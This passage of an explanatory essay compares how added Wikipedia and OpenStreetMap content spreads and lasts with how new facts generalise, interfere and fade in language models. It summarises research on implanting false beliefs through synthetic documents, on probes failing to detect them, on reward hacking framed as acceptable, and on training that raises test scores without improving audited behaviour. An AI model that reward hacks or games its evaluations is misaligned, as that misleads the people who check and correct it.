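In *Content Growth and Attention Contagion in Information Networks* (2018), Zhu, Walker and Muchnik reached a more optimistic conclusion from Wiki Education's student programme. The full analysis, in Zhu's doctoral thesis, *Bias, inequality, and polarization in modern digital information systems* (2021), starts with 3,296 existing articles to which students added at least 500 characters in 2016. The timing of these additions depended on when a course ran, so sudden public interest in a subject is unlikely to explain later changes.

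The researchers matched 2,766 of these articles with others of similar age, length and popularity that no student in the programme had expanded. Over the following six months, the students' articles received 12% more views than the matched articles. They also averaged 3.6 more edits and 2 more editors. The gain in views was larger for newer and less popular articles, reaching about 25% when students had added 6,000 characters.

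Zhu then followed the links from the expanded articles to 131,974 others. Views of the linked articles rose by only 0.8% on average, but the result depended heavily on whether the link was new. When a student added a link to a less popular article, its views rose by about 15% if the link came from another less popular article and by 22% if it came from a popular one. New links from less popular articles to popular ones made almost no difference.

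Adding a new link can bring an article many more readers than sending extra traffic through an existing one. Suppose an article has 1,000 views a week, 2% of its readers follow a certain link, and a student's additions bring in 120 more readers a week. If the link already existed, the linked article was already getting 20 views a week from it and gains only two or three more. If the student also created the link, the linked article gains about 22. That is a 22% increase for an article with 100 views a week, but only about 0.2% for one with 10,000.

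These are gains in readers. The study doesn't report whether anyone improved the linked articles as a result.

### Why the two results differ

The two studies differ in almost every respect that could matter:

| | Spanish cities | Student articles |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of articles | Random | By courses and students, then matched with similar articles |
| Subjects | Cities | Course topics |
| Language | French, German and Italian | English |
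| Follow-up | Four years | Six months |
| Extra editors a month per 2,000 characters added | 0.11 for two years, then none detectable | 0.21 |
| Extra growth in text | None detectable | Not measured |

The last row resolves most of the apparent conflict. The student study counted edits and views, and an article can receive many edits without getting longer. If those edits resembled the ones to the Spanish city pages, many of them corrected or polished what the students had written. Zhu didn't count such edits separately.

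The two increases were also similar relative to normal activity, at about a third each. The student articles received 3.6 extra edits on top of the usual 11 or so in six months, and the city pages normally had about one editor every three months. A study that stops after six months cannot distinguish an effect that lasts two years from a permanent one.

The kind of page may explain some of the remaining difference. Hinnosaar and colleagues suggest that added text attracts contributions to an undeveloped page by drawing attention and giving people ideas, but discourages them once the easy additions are gone. This fits Zhu's finding that long articles gained fewer extra edits than short ones. It also fits the 2019 working paper on the Spanish cities, where Hinnosaar and colleagues found that the number of editors increased more on newer pages in the first year. Neither study tested brand-new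 articles, the kind Women in Red mostly creates.

The Spanish experiment is better evidence on lasting growth because it was randomized and ran for longer. It didn't measure effects on linked articles, so the student study is better evidence on those.

### A map that started out nearly complete

Adding too much at the start may even put contributors off. OpenStreetMap is a world map that volunteers draw and correct, much as they write Wikipedia. Its organisers loaded US census maps early on, but because of an oversight only about 60% of US counties got a complete version. Abhishek Nagaraj's *Information Seeding and Knowledge Production in Online Communities* compares those counties with the rest, using data on more than 350 million contributions.

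The counties that started with more complete maps later received fewer contributions, and after ten years their maps were about 10% lower in quality, according to Hinnosaar and colleagues. But densely populated urban areas benefited from the fuller maps, and the most committed volunteers weren't discouraged anywhere.

Nagaraj attributes the result to a feeling of ownership. Someone who draws a street tends to feel responsible for it and keep it up to date, but nobody feels that way about a street from a census file. This is plausible for a map that shows who edited each object. Ownership probably matters less on Wikipedia, where the page doesn't show who wrote which sentence.

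Some mappers weren't convinced, and one objected in a 2018 post to OpenStreetMap's mailing list that US counties are too different to compare, since Maricopa County in Arizona has 4.3 million people and neighbouring Yavapai County has 228,000. But with about 3,000 counties, such differences should mostly average out unless the oversight affected one kind of county more than another, and the mapper gave no evidence that it had.

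A bot that fills a small Wikipedia with finished-looking pages may give its few editors more to check. Nagaraj's result suggests it may also leave newcomers with less that they want to write, but that evidence comes from a map, and nobody has run the equivalent test on an encyclopedia.

### Articles that no other article links to

An article can lead readers to a related one only by linking to it. Arora and colleagues found that 8.8 million Wikipedia articles, or 15%, were "orphans", with no incoming links from other articles. Orphans made up 78% of Egyptian Arabic Wikipedia and half of Vietnamese Wikipedia, two editions written largely by programs. They made up only 5% of English Wikipedia, but that was still more than 300,000 articles. Women's biographies were over-represented among them.

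Articles with no outgoing links were far rarer, at about 0.5%, since a writer can add those without editing any other page.

Arora and colleagues studied 36,707 orphans (articles that no other article links to) that gained at least one link in November 2022. They compared each with the same article in another language, where it was still an orphan. Views of the newly linked articles rose by 6.5% over the next three months, and nearly all of the increase came from readers who followed links within Wikipedia. Most of the articles had gained only one link.

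The articles may have gained links because their subjects were becoming popular, so the researchers also looked at 12,560 articles that had lost their incoming links. Views of those articles fell by 13%. A fall in readership seems unlikely to make an editor remove a link, so the links probably caused most of the change in views. The study can't show whether the readers who followed the new links would otherwise have read another article.

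Editors add links to about 35,000 orphan articles a month. At that rate, linking to all the existing orphans would take more than 20 years. The search tool that Wikipedia recommends to editors suggests where to add a link for only 18% of orphans. Arora and colleagues built a tool that checks which pages link to the same article in other languages, and it makes suggestions for 62%.

### One fact and five questions

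A model has no links for a reader to follow, so spillover has to happen in its weights or while it works out an answer. Suppose a developer adds several documents that all state, in various wordings but always with the name first, that Bernard Makuza was prime minister of Rwanda from 2000 to 2011. A tester could then ask:

| Question | Correct answer | Do the documents teach it directly? |
|---|---|---|
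| What office did Bernard Makuza hold in 2005? | Prime minister of Rwanda | Yes |
| Who was prime minister of Rwanda in 2005? | Bernard Makuza | No, because the name has to come last |
| Who was prime minister when Rwanda joined the East African Community? | Bernard Makuza | No, because the model also has to know that this was in 2007 |
| What office did he hold in 2005? (asked in Kinyarwanda) | Prime minister of Rwanda | No, because the words are different |
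| Who was prime minister of Uganda in 2005? | Apolo Nsibambi | No, and the model's answer shouldn't change |

Someone who had read the documents, spoke Kinyarwanda and knew when Rwanda joined the East African Community could answer the first four questions, and wouldn't start confusing Rwanda with Uganda. A model can get the first question right and still fail any of the last four.

### Facts learned in one direction

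The second question in the table is an example of the reversal curse. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) reported in *The Reversal Curse* that models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A".

*Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) describes a test of this with invented celebrities. For some, the name always came first in the text the model saw, as in a sentence stating that Daphne Barrington directed *A Journey Through Time*. For others, such as the composer Uriah Hawthorne, the description came first. The model was then tested on whether it could answer in the order it hadn't seen.

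The failure occurs because these models learn to predict each word only from the words before it, as *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains. A sentence that begins with Makuza's name trains the model to predict "Rwanda" after "Makuza", but not "Makuza" after "Rwanda".

A large collection usually states a famous fact in both orders, but rare facts are less likely to appear both ways. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) found in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that the problem persists for this reason even with trillions of tokens. To address it, they trained models on every text twice, the second time with the words in reverse order but the names intact. These models did far better on reversed questions.

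*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) reports success against the reversal curse by changing only the training data. But *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026) found that reversal worked only when training had made the model predict the name itself. Even then, the model seemed to store the two directions as separate entries. If that holds generally, a remedy gives the model a second fact to learn and doesn't teach it that the two are equivalent.

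Someone writing training documents can easily take the precaution of stating the important facts in both orders in each document, for example by naming Makuza in a list of Rwanda's prime ministers as well as giving his office in his biography. Wikipedia's orphans need a similar addition. An article on Makuza may link to the one on Rwanda's government, but a reader who starts from the government article won't find him until someone adds his name there. The sentence a volunteer adds often states the fact in the order that the biography left out.

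### Implied facts and other languages

The question about the East African Community requires two facts. Training on the documents about Makuza makes their wording more probable, but no step in training infers what else must be true. A model can still combine the two facts when it answers, particularly if it reasons first. But it has to recall both, and if it recalls each correctly 70% of the time, independently, it will recall both only 49% of the time.

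Adding a fact can even make a model's reasoning worse. *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (Sun, Aksitov and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies in which models reasoned incorrectly after new text was inserted, including one by Cohen and colleagues on the "ripple effects" of such changes. A curator who wants a model to know an important implication should therefore write it down. Writing down every implication soon becomes impractical, because a single term of office overlaps with thousands of events.

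It is less clear how well facts carry over between languages. Almeida and colleagues found that scores dropped sharply in Amharic and Tok Pisin. The models may have learned the facts from English text and been unable to use them in those languages, or the translations may just have been poor. A good score in French doesn't prove that facts carry over either, because a model may have read about the same event in French. A cleaner test would be to train a model on facts about invented people in one language and ask about them in another.

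Until someone shows that knowledge transfers reliably to small languages, a developer shouldn't assume that English documents about Rwanda will help people who ask in Kinyarwanda. Wikipedia's language editions don't share text automatically either. The Spanish cities experiment was possible only because French, German and Italian Wikipedia lacked material that Spanish Wikipedia already had.

### When a fact spreads too far

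The risk in the table's last question is that the new fact affects an unrelated answer. Sun and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied this with 1,320 short texts, each built around one of 12 words for a colour, place, job or food. One text claimed that people most often associate joy with the colour vermilion. After training on it, a model also described sand, polluted water and human skin as vermilion.

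To measure the effect, they took sentence openings on the same theme, such as "The color of the sand typically is", and compared the probability of the keyword before and after training:

$$S_{\text{prime}} = \text{average of } \frac{P_{\text{after}}(\text{keyword} \mid \text{opening})}{P_{\text{before}}(\text{keyword} \mid \text{opening})}.$$

A score of 1 means no change. A word can become 100 times as likely and still be very unlikely, so a high score doesn't always mean that the model gives wrong answers. But these models did sometimes use the keyword where it didn't belong. The effect was much weaker when the opening was about a different theme, such as countries instead of colours.

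The best predictor of the spread was how surprising the keyword was in its sentence. The keyword tended to spread if the model had given it a probability below about 1 in 1,000 before training, and hardly spread if the probability was higher. This pattern appeared after as few as three presentations of the text and held in all three model families tested, but the researchers couldn't explain it.

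A model that has just learned about a politician from a small Rwandan town might start giving that town as other Rwandans' birthplace. This kind of error is a particular problem for filling coverage gaps, because text on a neglected subject is full of names to which a model assigns low probability.

The danger is probably greater in fine-tuning than in pretraining. Even in the most widely spaced version of the experiment, the new text made up one in every 400 training examples, whereas a rare document in pretraining is one among billions. The models were also small or old by current standards, so the amount of spread may differ in the newest ones.

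Sun and colleagues found two ways to reduce it. One is to rewrite the text so that it leads up to the surprising word through intermediate steps. For the texts that had spread most, this cut the score by a median of 75% in Google's PaLM 2 and 50% in two smaller open models. Adding the text's logical consequences to the training data helped less. The other method is to discard the largest 8% of the changes that training makes to the weights, which cut the score by a median of 96% in PaLM 2. With both methods, the models still learned the original text.

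A curator can use the first method without access to the training code. A document that introduces the province, then the town and then the politician makes the town's name easier for the model to predict than a bare sentence does. It also reads more like a normal encyclopedia article.

### Behaviour that stays close to the training cases

Developers also hope for spillover when they train a model to behave well, because they can't anticipate every situation it will meet. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic report that training older versions of its model Claude on cases similar to those in a test improved their scores on that test, but not their results in separate audits of their behaviour.

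Other training generalised further. After a model was trained to advise people on ethical dilemmas, it almost stopped misbehaving on a test that put the model itself in fictional dilemmas. Training on documents that explained the principles Claude should follow also helped.

The study does not show that a model will learn Rwandan history better if its documents explain the reasons for events. A model can apply a principle to a situation nobody has written about, but it cannot work out from a principle who was prime minister in 2005. The study is more useful as a warning that if a curator writes practice questions and then tests the model on similar ones, the score may rise without any improvement elsewhere.

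### Working on related subjects together

Zhu and colleagues recommend that Wikipedia's editors work on groups of related articles instead of scattered ones, so that each article sends readers to the others. They illustrate the idea with $n$ articles that all link to one another and get equal numbers of visitors from outside. If a share $f$ of each article's readers follows each link, the total number of extra views, as a multiple of one article's outside visitors, is

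$$\sum_{k=2}^{n} \frac{n!}{(n-k)!}\, f^{\,k-1}.$$

With five articles and $f = 0.1$, the total is 2.73, or about 55% more views for each article. But this assumes that 40% of an article's readers go on to one of the other four, which is very high. Arora and colleagues cite an estimate that links of every kind account for only 38% of Wikipedia's page views. If 2% of readers follow each link, the gain is 8.5%.

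Zhu's thesis also includes a more realistic simulation, based on real traffic between articles. It gave 10% more outside visitors either to a group of connected articles or to similar articles scattered across Wikipedia. The connected articles got 106% more of the resulting extra attention than the scattered ones when every article in the group linked to every other, and 44% more when the groups were more loosely linked. Zhu calls these figures an upper bound, because editors already tend to work on related articles.

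The advice is still sound for Wikipedia if the aim is to reach readers. A volunteer who has just written about a neglected scientist can add links from a few popular pages where the name belongs, which takes minutes and may bring in more readers than another paragraph would. But the Spanish pages gained no detectable extra text in four years, so organisers should plan to write every article they want rather than count on those readers to cover the rest of the group.

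The reasons for adding clusters are different for models, and the evidence is weaker. Documents on a whole cabinet would mention each minister in several others' biographies, often in the reverse order, and could state the most useful implications outright. Documents on Uganda's government in the same years might also keep a model from answering questions about Uganda with facts about Rwanda. The experiments above make each benefit plausible, but none compared a model trained on a cluster with one trained on scattered subjects.

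A cluster also has to be small enough for the model to learn, because recall can collapse when too many subjects split a fixed share of the training text.

A developer could measure the spillover by leaving some subjects out. Given 40 cabinets, the developer could pick 20 at random and add documents about all but two ministers in each. For the other 20 cabinets, the developer would add nothing and pick two ministers in the same way. If the trained model does better on the 40 omitted ministers from the first group than on the 40 from the second, the documents helped with people they weren't about. Some of the omitted ministers will appear in their colleagues' biographies, so the developer should score facts that the added documents state separately from facts that they don't.

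## Whether a correction lasts: reverts, further training and retrieval

Most of the text that researchers added to Wikipedia's pages on Spanish cities in 2014 was still there four years later, although one editor deleted the Dutch additions within a day. Anyone can check what survived by comparing two versions of a page, but a developer who adds a fact to a language model can't make such a comparison, and later training can unintentionally weaken the fact.

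### What protects an edit on Wikipedia

Wikipedia keeps every version of a page, with a record of who made each change and when. If someone removes a good paragraph, any editor can restore it in seconds, but somebody has to notice first. Editors use watchlists to see each new change to the pages they follow. Citations also help keep good paragraphs in place, because an editor who doubts a paragraph can check its source before deciding whether to delete it.

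Whether a correction to Wikipedia lasts depends on the people watching the page. Hundreds of editors may watch the page on a famous politician, while the page on an obscure one may have a single watcher, who may stop logging in.

Editors can challenge a new Wikipedia biography within minutes, as they did with Donna Strickland's first one, but about half of the biographies that reach a deletion debate survive. Editors have also recreated thousands of deleted biographies.

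Text can also become wrong without being edited. An article that names the current health minister is out of date when someone else takes the job, and stays that way until an editor updates it. Bad text can last as long as good text if no competent editor checks it, as happened on Scots Wikipedia. A high survival rate is therefore a good sign only on pages that people check.

### Four ways to correct a trained model

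A developer who finds a gap after pretraining has four main options:

| Method | What changes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining | Potentially all the weights, through training on more documents | The documents, and computing time for what may be billions of tokens |
| Fine-tuning | All or some of the weights, through training on a smaller set of examples | Writing the examples, and a moderate amount of computing time |
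| Weight editing | The weights in a few layers, which a program alters to change a stated fact | Little computing time per fact |
| Retrieval | Only the text that the model reads before it answers | A search and a longer prompt for each question |

Researchers commonly test the durability of the first three methods in two ways. They ask the model about the new fact, train it on something else and ask again, or they leave the weights unchanged and argue against its answer to see whether it changes. With retrieval, durability depends on whether the source stays correct and the search keeps finding it.

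### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

Fine-tuning a model on missing facts can damage what it already knows. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues measured this damage in Google's PaLM 2-S in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They asked the model simple questions built from Wikidata, such as where a place is, and repeated each question many times with different worked examples in the prompt. They counted a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on question sets with different shares of unknown facts, and tested each copy on separate questions.

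The copies learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. As they learned them, they gave more wrong answers to the test questions, which were about other facts. The relationship was close to a straight line:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u.$$

Here $k$ is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned to answer, and $u$ is the corresponding share for unknown facts. If half of the training set consists of unknown facts, learning them all lowers accuracy by about 4 percentage points.

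The worst case was a copy trained only on unknown facts until it had learned them all. It correctly answered 56% of the test questions that the original model had always got right. When the researchers stopped its training early, at the point where accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked, it correctly answered 96% of those test questions.

Early stopping avoids most of the harm, but it ends training when the model has learned only a small fraction of the unknown facts. It suits a developer who wants to teach a model a way of answering, but it doesn't help fill a coverage gap.

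Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, confirmed the harm in newer open models and found a way to avoid most of it. They fine-tuned a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, and tested it on other facts that it had reliably known before:

| Training | New facts learned | Accuracy on the other known facts |
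|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Standard, without the unknown facts | None included | 95.8% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Self-distillation | Within 1.5 points of standard | About 91% |

In self-distillation, the developer first trains the model briefly on known facts and saves a copy. Training then continues on all the facts, with a penalty whenever the model's output probabilities move away from the copy's:

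$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}}.$$

The first term rewards the right answers, the second is the penalty, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The method cut the loss of old knowledge from about 15 points to 2 while the model learned almost as many new facts.

Kaplan and colleagues also looked for the cause of the damage. The new facts might have used up limited space in the model, or fine-tuning might have taught it to answer even when it lacked the facts. To test these explanations, they trained models on invented facts about things with either realistic names or random codes. After learning that a made-up city called Bergadena was in Greece, a model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Even a million facts about things with random codes did almost no harm. Neither explanation predicts that difference, so the main cause seems to be interference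 between things the model represents in similar ways.

A habit of answering may still affect how the model responds to questions it can't answer. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites work by Kang and colleagues in which models' responses to unfamiliar questions took the same form as the responses in the unfamiliar examples in their fine-tuning data.

Interference is a problem for a curator because neglected people and places have ordinary names. New facts about Rwandan ministers are probably most likely to disturb what a model knows about other Rwandan politicians. That damage would barely show up in a general test, so the curator should test the model on those politicians directly.

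The timing of the test also matters. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on new people quickly reduced recall of earlier ones, while the model learned about the new people more slowly. Mixing old material back in only partly helped, although general text did restore accuracy in the Active Reading experiments. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026), recall of old facts collapsed, recovered as training continued on the same new facts, and then declined more slowly. A developer who tests only once could therefore measure recall at its lowest or just after it has recovered.

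Fine-tuning sometimes fails to teach a model new facts at all. In *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models* (2026), a fine-tuned model scored as high as 80% on questions similar to its training data, but 0% on newly introduced entities with uncommon names.

### Twenty facts in a row

Corrections usually arrive over time, so an early one has to survive the training for later ones. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught 20 invented facts, one after another, to Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model. One was that a metal called zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. Some test questions ask for the fact itself, and others require the model to use it, such as whether a zorvathine vessel could hold liquid nitrogen.

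In one series, the model was trained on each fact repeated in two fixed formats, and in another, on 24 varied examples per fact. After the twentieth fact, it correctly answered 1% of questions about the first 19 facts with repetition and 46% with varied examples.

In a second experiment they taught a model one fact and then ten others, varying the method for each part separately. Accuracy on the first fact at the end was:

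| How they taught the first fact | Later facts taught by repetition | Later facts taught with varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

The method used to teach the later facts made a difference of about 38 points to whether the first fact lasted, but the method used to teach the first fact had no clear effect. A curator can't protect a correction just by teaching it well, because whether it lasts depends on what the next person trains the model on. On Wikipedia, by contrast, a careless edit to one article doesn't change the others.

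A curator filling real gaps can probably expect better figures than these, because most of the invented facts contradicted ordinary knowledge and the model was small. A curator who has all the documents at the start can also train on them together instead of one after another.

The model often retained a trace of facts it could no longer state. O'Neill and colleagues found 54 cases in which the model failed every question about a fact taught by repetition. In those cases, a sentence stating the fact kept a median of 69% of its original gain in log-probability. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result in models trained on an artificial grammar, where fine-tuning quickly suppressed a behaviour but the internal patterns behind it deteriorated only after much longer training.

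### Editing the weights directly

Weight editing is an attempt to change individual facts in a model without retraining it. MEMIT changes selected layers so that, for example, the model gives the right office for Makuza. AlphaEdit, a newer method, limits the changes to directions that have little effect on the model's existing knowledge. Both take little compute and can handle thousands of facts.

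The edits often fail when someone later fine-tunes the model for another purpose. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) edited several open models and then fine-tuned them on unrelated tasks such as common-sense reasoning. Across the three models they compared before and after fine-tuning, the share of successful edits fell by an average of 38% with full fine-tuning and 29% with LoRA, which saves compute by training only a small set of added weights.

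Results varied widely around the averages. Full fine-tuning lowered the success rate by 4.5% in GPT-J but by 74% in Llama 2. These are old models, so the exact figures matter less than the lack of a consistent pattern. Developers can't assume that an edit will survive fine-tuning, so they have to test it after each round.

AlphaEdit's edits were easier to erase than MEMIT's. Cheng and colleagues suggest this is because AlphaEdit puts its edits where they barely affect other outputs, so fine-tuning can overwrite them without making the model worse at the new task. If so, the property that keeps the edits from disturbing other facts also makes them easier to erase.

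*Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) found that edited facts survive fine-tuning less well than facts learned in pretraining. It proposes that this is because models learn pretraining facts from many wordings and store them across several layers, whereas an edit usually uses one wording and changes a few layers.

### Arguing with the model

A model can also drop a fact as soon as a user disputes it, even if the fact is still in its weights. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested this with false facts, since a model couldn't have learned those elsewhere. For each of 24 facts, they had a language model write about 40,000 documents, including news articles and textbook passages, that treated the fact as true. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages, one fact at a time. They compared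 the results with those from AlphaEdit and from asserting the fact in the prompt.

They challenged the models in several ways:

- telling the model that its training had included something false and that it should answer from first principles
- asking it to find the errors in a text that assumed the false fact
- having another model argue against the fact over four turns

The models trained on documents mostly kept to the new fact. One had learned that cakes bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F, and it used that temperature in related tasks too. Facts that contradicted basic knowledge held up less well. A model could use an inverse cube law of gravity to solve physics problems and still identify it as false when asked to criticise a text. When models got the new fact from the prompt, they often abandoned it if challenged. AlphaEdit performed poorly throughout. In a separate test, giving a reasoning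 model more time to think made little difference.

The category most relevant to coverage gaps is false events dated after the model's training data ended, because the model had read nothing that contradicted them. These held up well. Slocum and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the model's internal activity to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements, and these failed on every false event in this category. True facts about a neglected minister should be at least as easy to teach, since they also fill a gap in what the model knows.

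Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a similar limit when they added documents to a model's training that described reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, as acceptable. The documents were meant to keep the model from becoming broadly misaligned if later training taught it to reward hack. The model spoke favourably of reward hacking after reading them, but it still became broadly misaligned when it learned to do it. The researchers conclude that such documents can steer later training predictably when they add a new association, but have unpredictable effects when used to override an old one. By this reasoning, filling a gap is easier than correcting a widespread error.

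The method would need 8 billion documents to cover 10,000 biographies if each had 20 facts and each fact needed its own 40,000 documents. The total could be smaller, because one document can state many facts and a fact that doesn't contradict what the model has already learned probably needs far fewer documents. Still, nobody could check even a small part of such a collection by hand.

This training can also have side effects. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) reports that models trained this way became worse at telling real things from invented ones. The training documents were about false facts, so true ones might do less damage. But a developer who teaches a model about obscure ministers should still check that it doesn't start accepting invented ministers as real.

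Sutradhar and Roger wanted to avoid a separate training run for each set of facts. They trained one model on documents about thousands of false facts, each document beginning with its fact in a special tag, so that the model would treat any new fact in the tag as its own knowledge. On simple questions it did so 86% of the time, compared with 9% before the training. It gave up the fact more readily under push-back than models trained on that fact alone, and when the fact concerned an event after its cutoff date, it more often mentioned that the information came from the prompt. The experiment counted these mentions as failures, but a reader who wants to check a claim about a Rwandan minister would prefer to see them.

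### When in training to add the text

If later corrections are so fragile, an obvious alternative is to put the documents into pretraining. Models may absorb new facts less well towards the end of it, however. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition*, studied saved versions of the open model OLMo from different points in its pretraining. They treated certain rows of weights in each layer as memory slots and measured how evenly the model used them:

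$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is slot $i$'s share of the total activity. $H$ is high if the model draws on many slots and low if it relies on a few. It fell steadily during pretraining.

The researchers then trained each saved version on biomedical abstracts mixed with 130 invented paragraphs, each appearing ten times. Later versions learned less from the paragraphs and lost more of their general ability. Versions from about halfway through pretraining gave the best overall results.

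Many things change during pretraining, so the parallel decline doesn't prove that narrow memory use was the cause. Kim and colleagues found better evidence by artificially strengthening the least-used half of the slots in the final version. It then learned more and forgot less, although it still did worse than the halfway version.

*Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) found that larger models kept their ability to learn from new text for longer but could be expected to lose it eventually. Models that have trained on a lot of text for their size also seem harder to update. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026), OLMo 2 7B and Gemma 3 1B gained more from recent web pages than the more heavily trained Llama models did. Five of the six models tested also improved on older questions, probably because the recent crawl repeated many old pages.

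Adding documents early has a drawback, because more training follows. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, measured this by re-running the last 50 billion tokens of OLMo 2 1B's pretraining with some documents swapped in. They matched documents in pairs and inserted one from each pair, chosen by coin flip. In the main comparison, which included new Wikipedia pages, a document the model saw once became about 2% more probable per token than its partner.

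For documents from roughly the first sixth of this stage, at most 21% of the peak effect remained by the end. The fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that followed reduced the effect much less, leaving 89% of the average. These figures measure how probable the text was, and a 2% increase is far too small to let a model recite a fact. But they suggest that most of the fading happens while pretraining continues.

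Saving the documents for the end didn't help much either, because a document's position made little difference to the final effect. The learning rate falls to zero over this stage, so the model has less time to forget late documents but also learns less from them. Repeating documents helped more. For scientific papers, the effect grew almost in proportion to the number of times they appeared, up to 32.

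*Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that models forgot material less during later fine-tuning if some of it had already appeared in pretraining. The safest plan for a curator is probably to spread varied versions of the documents through pretraining and include some again at the end.

### Correcting the source and looking it up

A developer can also correct the Wikipedia article and let the model read it, without changing the weights. On the ListQA questions, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 34.6 out of 100 from memory and 84.7 with the relevant Wikipedia page. A single edit also reaches every system that reads the live page.

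In that test the researchers had already found the page. In practice a search program has to find it, and search has a long tail as well. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RPDR*, tested how often the answer appeared anywhere in the first ten Wikipedia passages that a search returned:

| Search method | Rarest subjects | Frequent subjects |
|---|---|---|
| BM25, which matches words | 62.6% | 53.8% |
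| NV-Embed, which matches meaning | 55.0% | 89.9% |
| RPDR, trained on questions about rare subjects | 74.5% | 81.3% |

Programs of the second kind turn each question and passage into a list of numbers and look for similar lists. They work well for famous subjects but tend to confuse obscure ones with similar names, such as Pope John X and Pope John XIX. Zhang and colleagues reduced this problem by generating thousands of training questions about little-read Wikipedia subjects. Their program still had trouble with unusual spellings, which plain word matching handles better. They therefore also built a version that chooses between their program and word matching.

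Even the best of these methods missed about a quarter of the answers on the rarest subjects. The true failure rate is probably higher, because a passage counted as a success if it merely contained the right words. Better search led to more correct answers, although one of the models that wrote them was as old as GPT-3.5.

Retrieval can't help when nobody has written the relevant page. In the fact-checking study of six world regions, access to Wikipedia widened the gap between the Global North and the Global South because Wikipedia had less information on the South. Retrieval also passes on any errors in the page. If someone vandalises a biography that only one person watches, a model may repeat the false claim until that person returns and corrects it.

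The system also has to search, and a model that decides when to search may not do so because it already has a plausible answer. Kusuma, Qorib and Ng (2026) explain in *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need* that models often can't identify the limits of their knowledge, and that the probability a model gives its own answer is a poor guide to those limits. They built a system that searches the model's original training text every time. A classifier judges whether any of the retrieved documents contains the answer, and if none does, the system replies "I don't know".

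Kusuma and colleagues report that giving the model a document from its own training text made its answers more accurate. Text that was too rare for the model to learn a fact from can therefore still be useful if the developer keeps it and makes it searchable. However, the system must then run a search for every question, including those the model could have answered alone.

Models can also learn an old error after it has been corrected. Web pages give both 26 and 27 August 1910 as Mother Teresa's date of birth. *Blind Men and the Elephant* tested models on many such disagreements and found that they tended to recall the account that appeared in more documents. If an editor corrects a date on Wikipedia but a hundred other sites keep the old one, a new model may well learn the old one. Retrieving the corrected article at least gives the model the right date.

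### Undoing a mistake

Suppose a volunteer writes that Bernard Makuza left office in 2001 instead of 2011. The article's history shows who made the change, and anyone can restore the correct year without affecting other articles. If a model is trained on a document with the same mistake, the developer will find it much harder to correct the model.

It is hard to tell from the model whether the document was part of its training. Banaei and colleagues had a second model that an outsider would never have, trained on the same text without the inserted documents. Even so, depending on the method, they could identify only 4% to 31% of the documents the model had seen once, if they accepted wrongly flagging 1% of the documents it had not seen.

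Removing the mistake can cause further damage. The developer can restore a version of the model saved before it was trained on the document, but that also discards everything the model has learned since. Training it on the correct year may disturb what it has learned about other ministers. Even if the model stops outputting 2001, the wrong year may still have left a trace in the weights, as most of the forgotten facts did in the experiment with zorvathine.

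Edits and fine-tuning that correct one model don't carry over to a new model trained from scratch, because the new model's weights start out random. A correction on Wikipedia can reach the new model, but only if it is still on the page when the developer collects the text, gets through the filters and appears often enough for the model to learn it. Developers therefore need to keep the documents and test questions for each correction and use both again every time they train a new model.

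## Who decides what is missing, and who can object

A developer who keeps documents and test questions for every correction still needs someone to decide which subjects need correcting. On Wikipedia, the people who choose to edit make that decision, and most of them are men. For a language model, the developer's staff and suppliers decide, and outsiders rarely learn what they chose.

### The articles changed more than the editors

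Women's share of biographies on English Wikipedia has risen by almost five percentage points since 2014, but surveys show no comparable change in women's share of editors. *The Wikipedia Gender Gap Revisited* (Hill and Shaw, 2013) provides the 2008 figures below. The later ones come from the Wikimedia Foundation's Community Insights surveys, as reported in Wiki Education's *Changing the face of Wikipedia* (2021), *Diversifying Wikipedia's U.S. editors* (2023) and *Wikipedia is missing people and perspectives* (2025).

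| Survey | Women among editors worldwide | Women among editors in the US or Northern America |
|---|---|---|
| 2008, as first reported | 12.7% | 17.8% (US adults) |
| 2008, adjusted | 16.1% | 22.7% (US adults) |
| 2021 report | 15% | 22% (Northern America) |
| Latest report as of August 2023 | 13% | |
| 2024 report | 14% | 16% to 18% in recent years (US) |

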